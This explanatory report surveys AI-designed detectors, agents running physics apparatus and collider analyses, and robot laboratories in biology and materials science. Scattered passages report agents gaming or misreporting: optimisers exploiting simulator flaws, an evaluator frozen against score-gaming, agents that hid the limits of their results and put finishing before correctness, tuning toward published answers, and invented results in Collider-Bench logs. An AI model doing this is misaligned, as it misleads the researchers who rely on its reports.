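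A separate program corrected the language models' proposals when they broke the rules. Zoccheddu and colleagues write that without this program, the search would have wasted most of its evaluations on invalid designs. The study's conclusion that language models "consistently generate valid" designs without special training therefore credits the models with work the program did. The researchers suggest that language models may be more useful for planning a search and dividing it into parts, while reinforcement learning does the optimisation.

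A newer model did well on a more detailed simulation. In *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to choose dimensions for a calorimeter at a future collider. The model could vary the width of the crystals, the length of their front segments and an offset in their alignment. For each proposal, other software simulated 1,000 electrons, adjusted two analysis settings and returned the results.

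The score was the signal-to-noise ratio divided by the estimated cost raised to the power of 0.35. A detector that cost twice as much would need a signal-to-noise ratio about 27 per cent higher to get the same score. The team chose that exponent, the allowed dimensions and the search rules.

Each of three runs tried 48 designs. All three ended with crystals 5 centimetres wide and front segments 10 centimetres long, which matched the best combination on the grid of allowed values. The runs ended with different offsets, but the simulation could not distinguish between them. The model needed fewer simulations to find the best region than an exhaustive search. Chung and colleagues did not build the calorimeter, and their result does not show that the model can design a better one than physicists can.

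*GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) gave an agent more freedom. The agent reads a request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation of the experiment, tests changes and writes a report. It can start with quick, rough simulations and move to detailed ones that take up to 500 times as much computing.

One request was for a calorimeter to measure electrons. GRACE compared three crystals, chose lead tungstate and then found that towers pointing towards the source of the particles worked better than a single block. Hill and Ryoo note that this matches the design of CMS, one of the large detectors at CERN. But their request had already named CMS as an example and specified its crystal and geometry, so GRACE hardly discovered the design itself.

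The size of the gain is also doubtful. The paper reports that the towers reduced the average error in measured energy from 2.26 to 1.38 per cent, an improvement of 38.7 per cent. But the three errors it lists for the single block average only 1.91 per cent, which would make the improvement 28 per cent. At the highest of the three energies, the towers had a larger error than the block, 1.31 per cent against 0.95.

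GRACE had more trouble with real detectors. Hill and Ryoo gave it a paper on DarkSide-50, a liquid-argon dark-matter experiment, and asked it to reconstruct and improve the design. GRACE's version had 75 light sensors, compared with 38 in the real detector, but it recorded less than a fifth as much light per unit of energy as Hill and Ryoo report for the real one.

GRACE then increased the number of sensors by a third, to 100, and reported three times as much light at the highest energy. The added sensors should collect only about a third more light, so the tripling probably comes from a fault in the simulation. Hill and Ryoo suggest that the extra sensors may have recovered light lost at the edges, but they urge caution about the figure.

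For ProtoDUNE, a prototype neutrino detector, GRACE again proposed going from 75 sensors to 100 and predicted 33 per cent more light. It got that figure by scaling up the result for 75 sensors, without fully simulating the new design. That starting result was also unrealistic, because the simulated detector recorded about 340 times as much light as the measured value quoted in the paper.

Hill and Ryoo defend these results by noting that both experiments' successors have more sensor coverage, but they concede that adding coverage is a well-understood principle and that GRACE did not model cost, schedule or engineering limits. DarkSide's successor also switches to silicon sensors, partly because they are less radioactive, a change GRACE could not have proposed from the geometry alone. Hill and Ryoo present the agent as a partner for exploring options and do not claim that it can produce a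 detector ready for construction. Reed and colleagues report that their agents turned a published concept for a much smaller component, a microwave waveguide, into a design ready for fabrication.

### What simulators leave out

An optimiser can exploit any simulator error that improves its score. When Urania calculated a detector's sensitivity at too few frequencies, it produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies, and these designs would have been almost useless for real signals. Krenn and colleagues prevented this by checking 100 frequencies in each range.

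The gains in the table account for quantum noise and laser noise, but not thermal noise, which includes tiny random movements in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated thermal noise for its simplified designs, those with very short cavities between mirrors were unacceptably noisy. The team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the movement, and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose detector would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

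To test manufacturing tolerances, the team changed one property at a time by 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, then readjusted the lasers and other controls. Readjusting them could recover most of the designs' performance, but some parts would need very precise manufacture. When the team changed every property at once by up to 0.1 per cent, sensitivity fell, but the team did not consider the loss unreasonable. It suggests including robustness in the score in future and acknowledges that controlling such detectors still needs study.

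Programmers can also include cost, as Chung and colleagues did. Their estimate covers the crystals and electronics, with an assumed surcharge for large crystals, and they do not claim it can replace a detailed engineering budget. The designer also has to decide how much performance is worth paying for, because changing the exponent that sets this trade-off could favour a different detector.

These replies work for problems physicists already know about. Physicists can add thermal noise to a simulator because they have a theory of it. But nobody had described the gas effect that disturbed the NIST pendulum, so a simulator of that experiment would probably have left it out. An AI-designed instrument may therefore need the same long search for hidden faults as any other instrument.

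### Whether people can understand the winning design

A design can score well without anyone knowing why it works. Krenn and Champion (2026) acknowledge that learning from such designs can be "extremely challenging". A team that doesn't understand its instrument will also find it harder to repair or adapt. Shalyt and colleagues object to black-box predictions for similar reasons.

An instrument design is easier to investigate than a neural network's prediction. It consists of familiar parts that obey known laws, so physicists can remove a part in the simulator and see what changes. Krenn and his colleagues did this with three of their gravitational-wave detector designs. In one case they accepted half the sensitivity in exchange for a simpler layout.

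They found that most of the successful designs they examined feed laser light into the arms from the side, whereas LIGO sends one beam through a central splitter. The general-purpose design also reads out its signal using a scheme similar to one physicists had already proposed, but returns a little of the light to the detector, which makes it 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz. Physicists could recognise both the existing idea and the program's new one.

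MELVIN also rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. Krenn expected two crystals to produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but one of MELVIN's designs produced it in many more. He eventually worked out that the design used the older technique, Scientific American reports. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) describes how physicists have learned new concepts from other computer-made designs.

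Language models offer another way to make designs understandable. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) describes a model that writes a short program to generate experiments for a whole family of quantum states, instead of a single design. A physicist can read the code and learn the general rule. The program also saves computing because larger experiments don't each need a new search. Physics World reports that the method sometimes fails to find a solution and that the state it produces does not always match the target exactly.

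### From one calorimeter to a whole collider

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions under which automated design should work: a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined score. Collider design easily meets the first condition, but the other two are harder to meet.

Chung and colleagues simulated one part of a detector, using electrons of a single energy, and varied three of that part's dimensions. A whole detector has far more dimensions and must measure many kinds of particle at once. In *AI-assisted design of experiments at the frontiers of computation*, Vischia (2025) describes gradient-based detector design as being at the proof-of-concept stage. He considers the computing demands of larger models prohibitive and thinks that reaching the complexity of a typical collider experiment will require "a change in paradigm". Designing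 a detector also leaves out the collider's accelerator, tunnel, power and cooling.

Better computers and faster approximations of simulators could reduce this problem, but they would not settle how designs should be scored. Physicists want future colliders to measure the Higgs boson precisely and to search for particles that could explain dark matter, and the best design for one purpose may be poor for the other. AI could help by working out the best collider for each set of priorities and its cost. People would still have to agree on the priorities, as they do now through international planning exercises.

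Instruments that depend on new technology are also harder for AI to design. Many components of the Large Hadron Collider did not exist when physicists began planning it. A program can't reliably choose a magnet that nobody has made, because the simulator needs figures for the magnet's strength, cost and failure rate, and engineers get those by building and testing prototypes.

Kaplan's prediction that AI will be building any collider under construction in 2036 therefore goes well beyond this evidence. By then, AI could plausibly design many parts of a detector, since physicists can simulate each part and specify what it should achieve. To design the whole collider, AI would also have to decide what the machine is for, which unproven technologies to rely on and how much each improvement is worth. Krenn, Chung and their colleagues made similar decisions themselves before starting their searches.

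## Can AI operate physics apparatus and analyse the data?

By October 2026, AI agents had calibrated small instruments that a computer could already control, taken measurements with them and turned the data into results. They had also carried out most steps of a collider analysis on archived data. People still chose the goals, checked the results and did nearly all the physical work.

The most detailed evidence comes from Reed and colleagues, the University of Maryland group whose agent set up a diamond spectrometer. They describe six projects from their own laboratory. In one, the agent controlled live hardware; in two, it analysed data people had already recorded; and in three, it worked only with simulations or synthetic data.

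### How the Maryland loop works

Before a long run, the researcher and the agent agree on a goal, limits and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each result. They then freeze the evaluator so that the agent can't raise its score by changing the rules. They also test it on cases with known answers.

The agent then reads the records of earlier attempts and proposes a change. It runs the new experiment or simulation, the evaluator scores the outcome, and the agent writes down what it learned. A score that beats the previous best must pass a further check before it counts. Depending on the settings, that check may be a test program or a separate agent that has not seen the first agent's reasoning. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, time runs out or a person stops it.

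With live hardware, the agent submits a complete list of settings to an ordinary program and never controls the instruments directly. The program rejects the list if a value is missing or outside the agreed range. Otherwise, the laboratory's existing control software applies the settings. This protects the equipment from unsafe settings, provided that people have thought of all the limits that matter.

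### An uncalibrated spectrometer

The Maryland spectrometer detects hydrogen nuclei in water. In a magnetic field B, their signal has a frequency f = γB, where γ is about 42.58 megahertz per tesla. The agent did not know the field, so it measured it with the diamond sensor. The reading of 20.95 millitesla puts the hydrogen signal near 892 kilohertz, and the agent found the signal there 61 minutes after starting. The spectrometer's "pump" strengthens the signal by transferring magnetisation from electrons in a dissolved chemical to the hydrogen nuclei. The agent then ran a control with the pump off, which confirmed that the spectrometer could not detect the water without it.

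After calibrating its pulses, the agent spent the rest of the 20.8-hour run improving the precision. The evaluator calculated

score = 1 / (σ√T)

where σ is the uncertainty in the frequency, in hertz, and T is the length of the measurement in hours. To find σ, it compared the uncertainty expected from noise with the scatter between repeated measurements and used whichever was larger. Unexplained drift therefore lowered the score.

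The score rose from 0.74 to 2.51. In the best measurement, the agent determined the frequency to within 0.97 hertz, or about one part in a million, in ten minutes. Ten measurements at the same settings had uncertainties from 0.97 to 2.1 hertz, with a median of 1.47. Reed and colleagues compare the best result with the resolution of about 1 hertz that other groups have achieved with similar sensors. The comparison is loose because the agent's figure is a precision, which is how closely one can locate a single signal, whereas resolution is the ability to separate two neighbouring signals.

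Drift limited 25 of the 34 scored measurements. The agent noticed that the hydrogen frequency was 32 to 36 hertz higher after the pump had been off for half an hour. It also found that the magnetic field changed by up to 0.7 microtesla, which would shift the frequency by about 30 hertz according to the formula above. It spent most of the last five hours testing whether this effect explained the scatter between measurements, but the result was inconclusive.

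A later audit by independent agents found that the agent had also ended its search too early. It declared the search complete after 17 hours of a 36-hour budget, although the score was still rising at the longest pulse spacing it had tried.

### Five projects without live hardware

The table gives the main results of all six projects. Reed and colleagues do not rate their agents on King's scale of autonomy, so the levels are approximate.

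| Project | What the agent worked with | Amount of work | Main result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the spectrometer | Live hardware | 151 experiments in 20.8 hours | Uncertainty of 0.97 Hz at best, 1.47 Hz median | 3 |
| Modelling light from defects in boron nitride | Recorded data | 101 models in four days | Fitting error of 0.83, against 2.13 for the group's published model | 3 |
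| Reading the directions of 2,178 tiny magnets | Recorded data | About a dozen campaigns and sessions over two months | Under 2% of directions wrong | 2 |
| Mapping electric currents with a neural network | Synthetic data | 38 experiments, about 110 hours of processor time | 33% less error than the group's published network | 3 |
| Designing a microwave waveguide | Simulation | 418 simulations in six days | 2.7 times the drive strength of the best early design | 2 to 3 |
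| Finding pulse sequences for quantum sensors | Simulation | 49 experiments in 16 hours | About 30 times less error than the benchmark for the most robust sequence | 2 to 3 |

The boron nitride project best shows an agent doing more than maximising a score. Defects in this material glow under laser light, and physicists explain the glow with a model of the energy levels that electrons move between. Adding levels almost always improves the fit, so the agent also withheld the data for one laser power at a time and tested whether each promising model could predict it. The agent rejected six models that had set new best scores, five because they predicted the withheld data worse and one because it was physically inconsistent.

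Its chosen model has eleven levels, two more than the group's own. Two of the features it added have no counterpart yet in theoretical calculations, and a different family of models with fourteen levels fits almost as well. The group will need new measurements to decide between them.

The pulse-sequence project shows what can go wrong with a fixed score. Quantum sensors lose their signal as the spins inside them fall out of step, and a well-chosen series of pulses can delay this. One sequence had 753 times less error than the published benchmark in the evaluator's simulation. But when the researchers added random variations in the local field, as a real sensor would have, that sequence soon did worse than the benchmark. A sequence with a lower score beat the benchmark in every robustness test. The agent had warned that the top sequence was fragile, but it could do so only because the project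 included tests beyond the main score.

In the waveguide project, the 2.7-fold gain is relative to the agent's own early designs, so it doesn't measure the agent against a human engineer. The final design reflects 81 per cent of the microwave power and needs an extra component to protect against reflections. The agent tried 4,896 circuits to reduce the reflections, but none met the target. Manufacturing and testing were still under way when the group published.

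The magnet project needed the most human help. The team's sensor was too far from the magnets to show each one's direction clearly, so the agents had to infer the directions from a blurred image. The method that worked assumes that each magnet flips at most once as the applied field increases, which rules out most possible answers. The team had proposed this method more than a year earlier but lacked the computing power for it, and the agents later suggested it independently.

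### What people did, and what nobody measured

In all six projects, people chose the problem and decided what would count as a good answer. In several, they also intervened during the work. They corrected the waveguide agent's physics twice, and when the pulse-sequence agent had stopped making progress after three hours, a single instruction to consult the literature led to its biggest improvement. The agent needed that instruction even though it had a library of 89 relevant papers from the start, though a student might have needed the same advice.

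During development, Reed and colleagues found that agents often failed to disclose the limits of their results and prioritised finishing a task over getting it right. Agents also did not check whether answers were physically plausible, and judged claims by who had made them, so a user's mistake could go unchallenged. The researchers wrote instructions to counter these problems, but acknowledge that no framework can remove the risk of error. They also found agents poor at judging which questions were worth pursuing and when to abandon an idea.

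The study did not measure the framework's overall performance. All six projects produced something useful, but they were selected examples, and nobody ran the same projects without the framework for comparison. The study therefore shows that an agent can commission a sensitive instrument, but it gives no success rate that another laboratory could rely on.

### Lasers, magnets and quantum devices

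Logan Wright's team at Yale University has also put a language model in charge of apparatus, in an experiment on how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Anthropic's Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and that it can do a week's worth of human work in one night. The Russian site 72news.ru credits New Scientist for its account of the experiment.

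Neither article reports how accurate the measurements were or how the team estimated the human time. If a night is 12 hours and a working week is 40, the speed-up is a little over threefold. Part of that may come from running overnight, which an ordinary script can also do. The set-up is at level 3 if Claude uses each result to choose the next pulse, and lower if it works through a fixed list.

Wright's approach is to put every input and output of an experiment under machine control and then let the AI operate the machines. The first step is often most of the work, which is why physicists could automate some of these tasks before language models were good enough. Researchers at the Australian National University, for example, let a learning algorithm control three laser beams to cool a trapped gas from about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero to billionths of a degree. According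 to Lab Manager, the algorithm found ways of adjusting the lasers that a person wouldn't have guessed, such as raising and lowering the power of one while another compensated.

Language models add the ability to change the plan when something unexpected happens. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026), agents running on GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models operated a microscope that images magnetic patterns. One agent had to turn a striped pattern into skyrmions (tiny magnetic whirls) without a set procedure. At its seventh step, a pulse it had chosen wiped out the skyrmions, but the agent created new ones and carried on. This is level 3 work. The mistake did no lasting harm because the sample can form the pattern again.

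*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) also describes an agent that recovered from failed measurements on diamond sensors similar to Maryland's. The paper's benchmark tests how well an agent can interpret a standard measurement of the sensor's spins, and newer language models did substantially better on it than older ones. So part of the progress comes from the models, and laboratories that have already connected their instruments may benefit from the next model with little extra work.

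Agents have also worked on larger and more delicate equipment. Northeastern University (2026) describes an agent that aligns samples and operates X-ray equipment, changing its approach as it works. Reed and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent brought a 112-qubit superconducting quantum processor into operation. Each qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, needs its own calibration, so the job is repetitive enough to suit a machine. Both systems fit level 3, but only within narrow tasks.

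Everyday practice is further behind. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that wrote control programs for trapped ions at Duke University and used them to compensate for changes in the magnetic field, but it also calls the cycle of measuring, interpreting and adjusting in quantum laboratories "largely manual". Some agents have so far worked mainly with simulated equipment. In *QuOptLab* (2026), one agent analyses the results of a quantum-optics experiment in a virtual laboratory and proposes changes, while another adjusts the instruments.

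### Tuning accelerators and the Mu2e experiment

Operators of particle accelerators must adjust many magnets and other components together, and they already do this by computer. In 2025, Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler showed that a language model could tune one subsystem of an accelerator from instructions in ordinary language. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) cites this result as a precursor to its own work. Tuning one subsystem is a bounded task, so it is closer to level 1 than level 3, even if the model makes many adjustments in a row.

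A more ambitious project has funding but no published results yet. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy selected 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, including one that will use AI to help run Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, that looks for muons turning into electrons. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, Sarah Demers, a Yale physicist who works on Mu2e, says that tuning such machines can feel "more of an art than a science". She says that how well Mu2e runs depends on choices such as the strength of the magnetic fields, how long they stay on, the position of the target and which systems are in use.

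An agent's work will be harder to score on Mu2e than on the Maryland spectrometer. The agent can't tune the magnets by counting how many muons turn into electrons, because these conversions are so rare, if they happen at all. It will need a substitute measure, such as the number of muons that stop in the target, but a setting that improves this number could also let in more background particles that imitate the signal. The pulse sequences at Maryland failed in a similar way when the score left out a property of real sensors.

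### From recorded collisions to a measured value

Collider data give agents a different kind of opportunity, since nearly all the work after the experiment takes place on computers. It still takes years. Software first converts the detector's electrical signals into the paths and energies of particles. Physicists then write rules to select collisions that look like the process they want to study. They simulate that process, and others that resemble it, to learn how many of the wanted collisions the rules keep and how many unwanted ones get through. The result is often a cross-section, which measures how likely the process is:

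cross-section = (N − B) / (ε × L)

Here N is the number of collisions that pass the selection, B is the expected number of unwanted collisions among them, ε is the fraction of wanted collisions that pass, and L measures how many opportunities for a collision the machine provided.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating B and ε. Suppose that 1,200 collisions pass and the team expects 1,000 of them to be background, so it counts the other 200 as signal. If the true background is 1,050, only 150 are signal, and the published cross-section would be a third too high. Physicists therefore spend much of their time estimating how wrong each part of the simulation might be. Once they have settled their methods, they "unblind" the data they had hidden from themselves and calculate the answer.

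Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave agents nearly all of the work after particle reconstruction. The agents used archived data from two experiments at LEP, CERN's previous large collider, and public data from CMS at the Large Hadron Collider. They received a short request, such as to measure how often Z bosons decay into particles made of quarks, and a general guide to such analyses. They then chose the rules for selecting collisions, estimated backgrounds and uncertainties, calculated the result and wrote a paper. Other agents reviewed each stage, and a person had to approve the unblinding.

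People did more of this work with earlier systems. Moreno and colleagues contrast their approach with two others: Gendreau-Distler and colleagues' agent wrote code for a Higgs boson measurement within a fixed sequence of steps, and Badea and colleagues gave their agent feedback after every attempt. Moreno and colleagues' system is at the upper end of level 2 on King's scale, because it plans the whole workflow but can't take more data to answer new questions that arise from the results.

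### How the agents' results compare with published ones

One analysis in Moreno and colleagues' paper looks for Higgs bosons decaying into tau particles, heavy relatives of the electron. Physicists already know this decay well, so the analysis tests whether an agent can reach an established result. But an agent that can read the literature may find the accepted answer there and, without intending to cheat, keep adjusting its methods until its result matches.

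Another analysis measured the "Lund plane", a map of how quarks and gluons radiate energy, for the first time in LEP data. The researchers believe it is the first new result of its kind that an AI agent has produced autonomously. The agent had no earlier LEP measurement to copy, but this also means nobody can check the result against one. LEP shut down in 2000, so the result also suggests a way to get new physics from old machines' data. Demers told Quanta Magazine that reviving an old experiment's data used to mean getting obsolete computers and code working again, which was rarely worth the trouble.

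Moreno and colleagues think particle physicists underestimate what agents can do. They present most of their analyses as demonstrations and say experts must check any result before it counts as science. After a quick look, an expert would usually take an agent's report for the work of a junior graduate student. A quick look is a reasonable test of presentation, but it would not reveal a background estimate that is 5 per cent wrong.

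Agents do less well in tests with many tasks. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang, Palacios Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, using only the published papers and public software. The papers leave out many details, so the agents had to fill the gaps with physical reasoning and trial and error. The evaluator compared the number of collisions each agent predicted with the correct number, and a language model searched the logs for invented results. No agent reliably did better than a physicist working with the AI. The agents worked with simulations rather than real data, but these tests are a better guide to reliability than a few successful demonstrations.

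Agents have done well on some narrower problems. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a team of agents searched a simulated dataset for an unknown particle that the dataset's creators had hidden in it. According to Moreno's group, the agents' methods were comparable to the best that people had designed for the same dataset, and the agents found some standard strategies without being told about them.

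*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that BESIII, a particle-physics experiment in Beijing, has adopted Dr. Sai for regular use. Dr. Sai is a group of agents that turns a request in ordinary language into a complete analysis. The paper gives a success rate of over 90 per cent, which measures how often the workflow runs successfully. A workflow can run from start to finish and still use the wrong background. Dr. Sai is probably at level 2, since physicists ask the questions and judge the answers.

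*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) tried to reduce the risk of copying. Its agent followed steps the researchers had specified to reconstruct a published quantity from simulated collisions at a collider proposed in China. They instructed it not to tune its analysis to the published numbers, and compared the results only after fixing the method. The agent then investigated a question with no known answer. This is level 2 again. The researchers conclude that a single success under supervision does not show that an agent can identify all the important uncertainties or replace a collaboration's internal review.

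### Building, wiring and repairing

None of these agents built, wired or physically repaired the apparatus it used. At Maryland, people had mounted the diamond, positioned the magnets and connected the electronics before the agent's first measurement. For the collider analyses, thousands of people had done the equivalent work years earlier.

Software can deal with some faults on its own. QuEra, a quantum-computing company, says that Claude developed a program that recovers a critical laser system within seconds of certain failures (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*). This is the company's claim about its own product. The program also only changes the settings of a laser that still works, and someone would have to replace a burnt-out one.

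Robots have begun to assemble optical equipment. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a robot arm that puts optical parts roughly in place and then aligns them with a special tool, because an error of a fraction of a degree can make a laser beam miss the detector. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Choi and colleagues later used this kind of system to build a tabletop laser cavity, in which light bounces between mirrors, and to realign it after a disturbance. A machine can therefore build a piece of physics apparatus, at least when the parts are ready-made and fit on a table. The researchers had also introduced the misalignment deliberately, so they knew the robot could correct it.

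Hidden faults, like the gas effect at NIST, are a bigger obstacle. The Maryland agent suspected that its pump was disturbing the magnetic field, but it could only change the settings that people had connected to its control program. It could not move a magnet or insulate the sample to test this.

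## What have robot laboratories in chemistry, materials and biology shown?

Biology, chemistry and materials science have the longest record of machines choosing and carrying out physical experiments. Robots in these fields have matched yeast genes to enzymes, found a compound that blocks a malaria enzyme and made dozens of inorganic materials. They do best when an experiment uses standard containers and repeats the same few movements thousands of times. People still have to clear jams and replace supplies, and in the best-known case they also had to correct the published results.

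### Adam and the missing genes

Adam, the first robot scientist from Ross King's group, began operating at the end of 2005 and studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), but not which genes produced them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for these genes.

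It began with a logical model of the chemical reactions in a yeast cell and identified the enzymes whose genes were unknown. For each one, it looked up the genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast's DNA for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene produces that enzyme.

Adam then used the model to predict what would follow if a hypothesis were true. A strain of yeast without the gene should respond differently to a certain nutrient. To test this, Adam grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient. In its simplest form, the comparison is

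effect = (mutant with nutrient − mutant without) − (normal with nutrient − normal without)

where each term is a measure of growth. A nutrient may make all yeast grow faster, so subtracting the second bracket leaves only the difference that the missing gene makes. An effect near zero counts against the hypothesis.

Adam's three robot arms carried plates of yeast between a freezer, liquid dispensers, incubators and optical readers. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days. Software analysed the growth curves and determined whether they supported the hypothesis. In early work on one group of reactions, Adam also chose experiments to keep down the total cost of identifying the genes, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*.

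Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of these by hand and found evidence for another six in the literature. The remaining three rested on Adam's work alone.

Adam also reached a wrong conclusion. It tested one gene with 11 nutrients and concluded that the gene produced an enzyme called glutaminase. But the gene produces part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could also explain the growth patterns Adam observed. Adam's model did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider that explanation. The gene may do both jobs.

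### Eve and the search for drugs

King's group built its second robot, Eve, to find drugs for neglected tropical diseases. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) explain that the group first engineered one yeast strain to depend on a malaria parasite's version of the enzyme DHFR and another to depend on the human version. Eve grew the strains together, added one compound to each sample and looked for compounds that slowed the strain with the parasite enzyme but not the one with the human enzyme.

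Eve worked in three modes. It first tested compounds one after another, then retested the promising ones at several doses. In the third mode, it fitted a statistical model relating a compound's structure to its activity, used it to choose the next compounds to test, and updated it with the results.

Its best-known find is TNP-470, a compound that researchers had already investigated as a cancer drug. Later enzyme tests showed that it blocked DHFR from the parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at a concentration of 0.16 micromolar, while blocking the human enzyme took more than 165 micromolar, about 1,000 times as much. The tests did not show that the compound cures people. Their main new finding was that it also acted on DHFR, since other researchers had already shown that it slowed a different malaria parasite.

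The TNP-470 finding came from screening a collection of about 1,600 existing drugs in the first two modes, which do not involve learning. Williams and colleagues thought the collection was too small to justify using the third mode. The finding is therefore better evidence for fast, reliable automation than for a machine's ability to choose experiments.

They tested the learning mode on a larger library of 14,400 compounds. Eve screened 4,800 of them and then chose 96 more in each of three rounds. To estimate the savings, the group simulated thousands of cycles using results from a complete screen. In their example, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest, after allowing for the value of the drugs this would miss. People still designed the tests, maintained the robot and started some of the programs between stages.

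### How a laboratory picks its next experiment

A self-driving laboratory usually has more candidates than it can test. After each round, its software predicts a value for every untested candidate and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A common rule for choosing between them is

score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

where k is a number that sets how much the laboratory values trying something uncertain. Suppose that the goal is the highest possible value and k = 2.

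| Candidate | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 74 |
| B | 62 | 8 | 78 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 70 |

The laboratory runs B, although A has the highest predicted value, because A will probably turn out close to 70 while B could be much better. Testing B will also provide more information for improving the model. The laboratory would run A if k were below about 1.3, and C if k were above 6.

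If B's measured value is only 60, the model will lower its predictions for similar candidates, and A will probably come next. Eve used a related rule that favoured compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. It chose them in batches, however, because testing one compound at a time would have wasted most of a plate.

The rule only works if people can reduce the aim to a number and define the candidates. If the software misreads a measurement, the error will also affect the next choice. The main dispute about A-Lab in Berkeley, California, was over how its measurements were read.

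### A-Lab's new materials

The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run A-Lab together. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the pattern with those of possible compounds.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind that predicted which compounds would be stable. Software planned recipes from published examples and, when a recipe failed, used the results to plan a new one.

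Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned A-Lab's results in posts on X. In March 2024 he and others published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Much of the critique concerned disorder. The calculations usually assume that each element in a crystal has its own positions, but in a real furnace two metals may share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar diffraction patterns, so software that checks only for the ordered version may report a new compound when the robot has made a known one. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

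Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. He also wrote that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" (a more careful fit to the diffraction data). He said the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

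*Nature* eventually published a correction in which Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed the word "novel" from the paper's title, along with one compound that their training data had included by mistake. They also re-analysed the remaining 40 compounds by hand, confirming 36 and finding the diffraction data inconclusive for four. Reviewers checked this analysis.

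A-Lab's success rate therefore fell from 41 of 58 targets (71 per cent) to 36 of 57 (63 per cent), which is still about two compounds a day. The correction supports the claim that a robot laboratory can follow a plan and make many of the compounds on a list, but the paper no longer contains the claim that A-Lab made materials unknown to science. The critics and the team still disagree about how far diffraction alone can establish what the robots made.

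Other groups have had the same problem. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a study by Prein and colleagues that made seven of 16 predicted compounds, six of which had appeared in earlier reports. It notes that a compound missing from the standard crystal database may appear elsewhere in the literature, so a database search can't establish that it is new. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends checking ambiguous diffraction results with a different kind of measurement.

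Software has improved at reading diffraction patterns but still needs checking. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), a language model helped choose experiments on materials that conduct lithium ions. The researchers inspected the patterns by hand and found that the software had identified the main component of every sample, but had missed some minor impurities and sometimes fitted several compounds to a single peak. A specialist checked every automated result in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 attempted syntheses. Such checks take time, and A-Lab now produces a lot of data. One dataset in *The Precursor Genome* (2026) contains 1,351 scans of 1,035 samples.

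### Almost 2,000 hypotheses about yeast

King has since returned to yeast research with a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines Adam's logical approach with language models.

The system starts with about 60,000 facts about yeast. A program searches them for patterns, such as a group of genes whose loss makes yeast more sensitive to lithium. It then uses measurements of amino acids in yeast cells to check whether strains lacking those genes tend to contain more or less of a particular amino acid. In the lithium example, the strains contained less arginine, so the system proposed that adding arginine would protect yeast from lithium. It produced 1,933 such hypotheses, covering 16 amino acids.

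Language models then designed experiments that the laboratory's equipment could perform. Robots grew the yeast, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals in the cells. Each experiment included a control with a different compound, to check whether any effect was specific to the compound in the hypothesis.

The paper evaluates nine hypotheses, less than half a per cent of the total. In three cases, the effect on the yeast was in the predicted direction and specific to the added compound. In three others, the effect was in the opposite direction, and in the last three there was no clear effect. For example, arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, as the system had predicted, but did not protect it from lithium. The caffeine experiment was the only one of the three successes in which the added compound built up inside the cells as expected.

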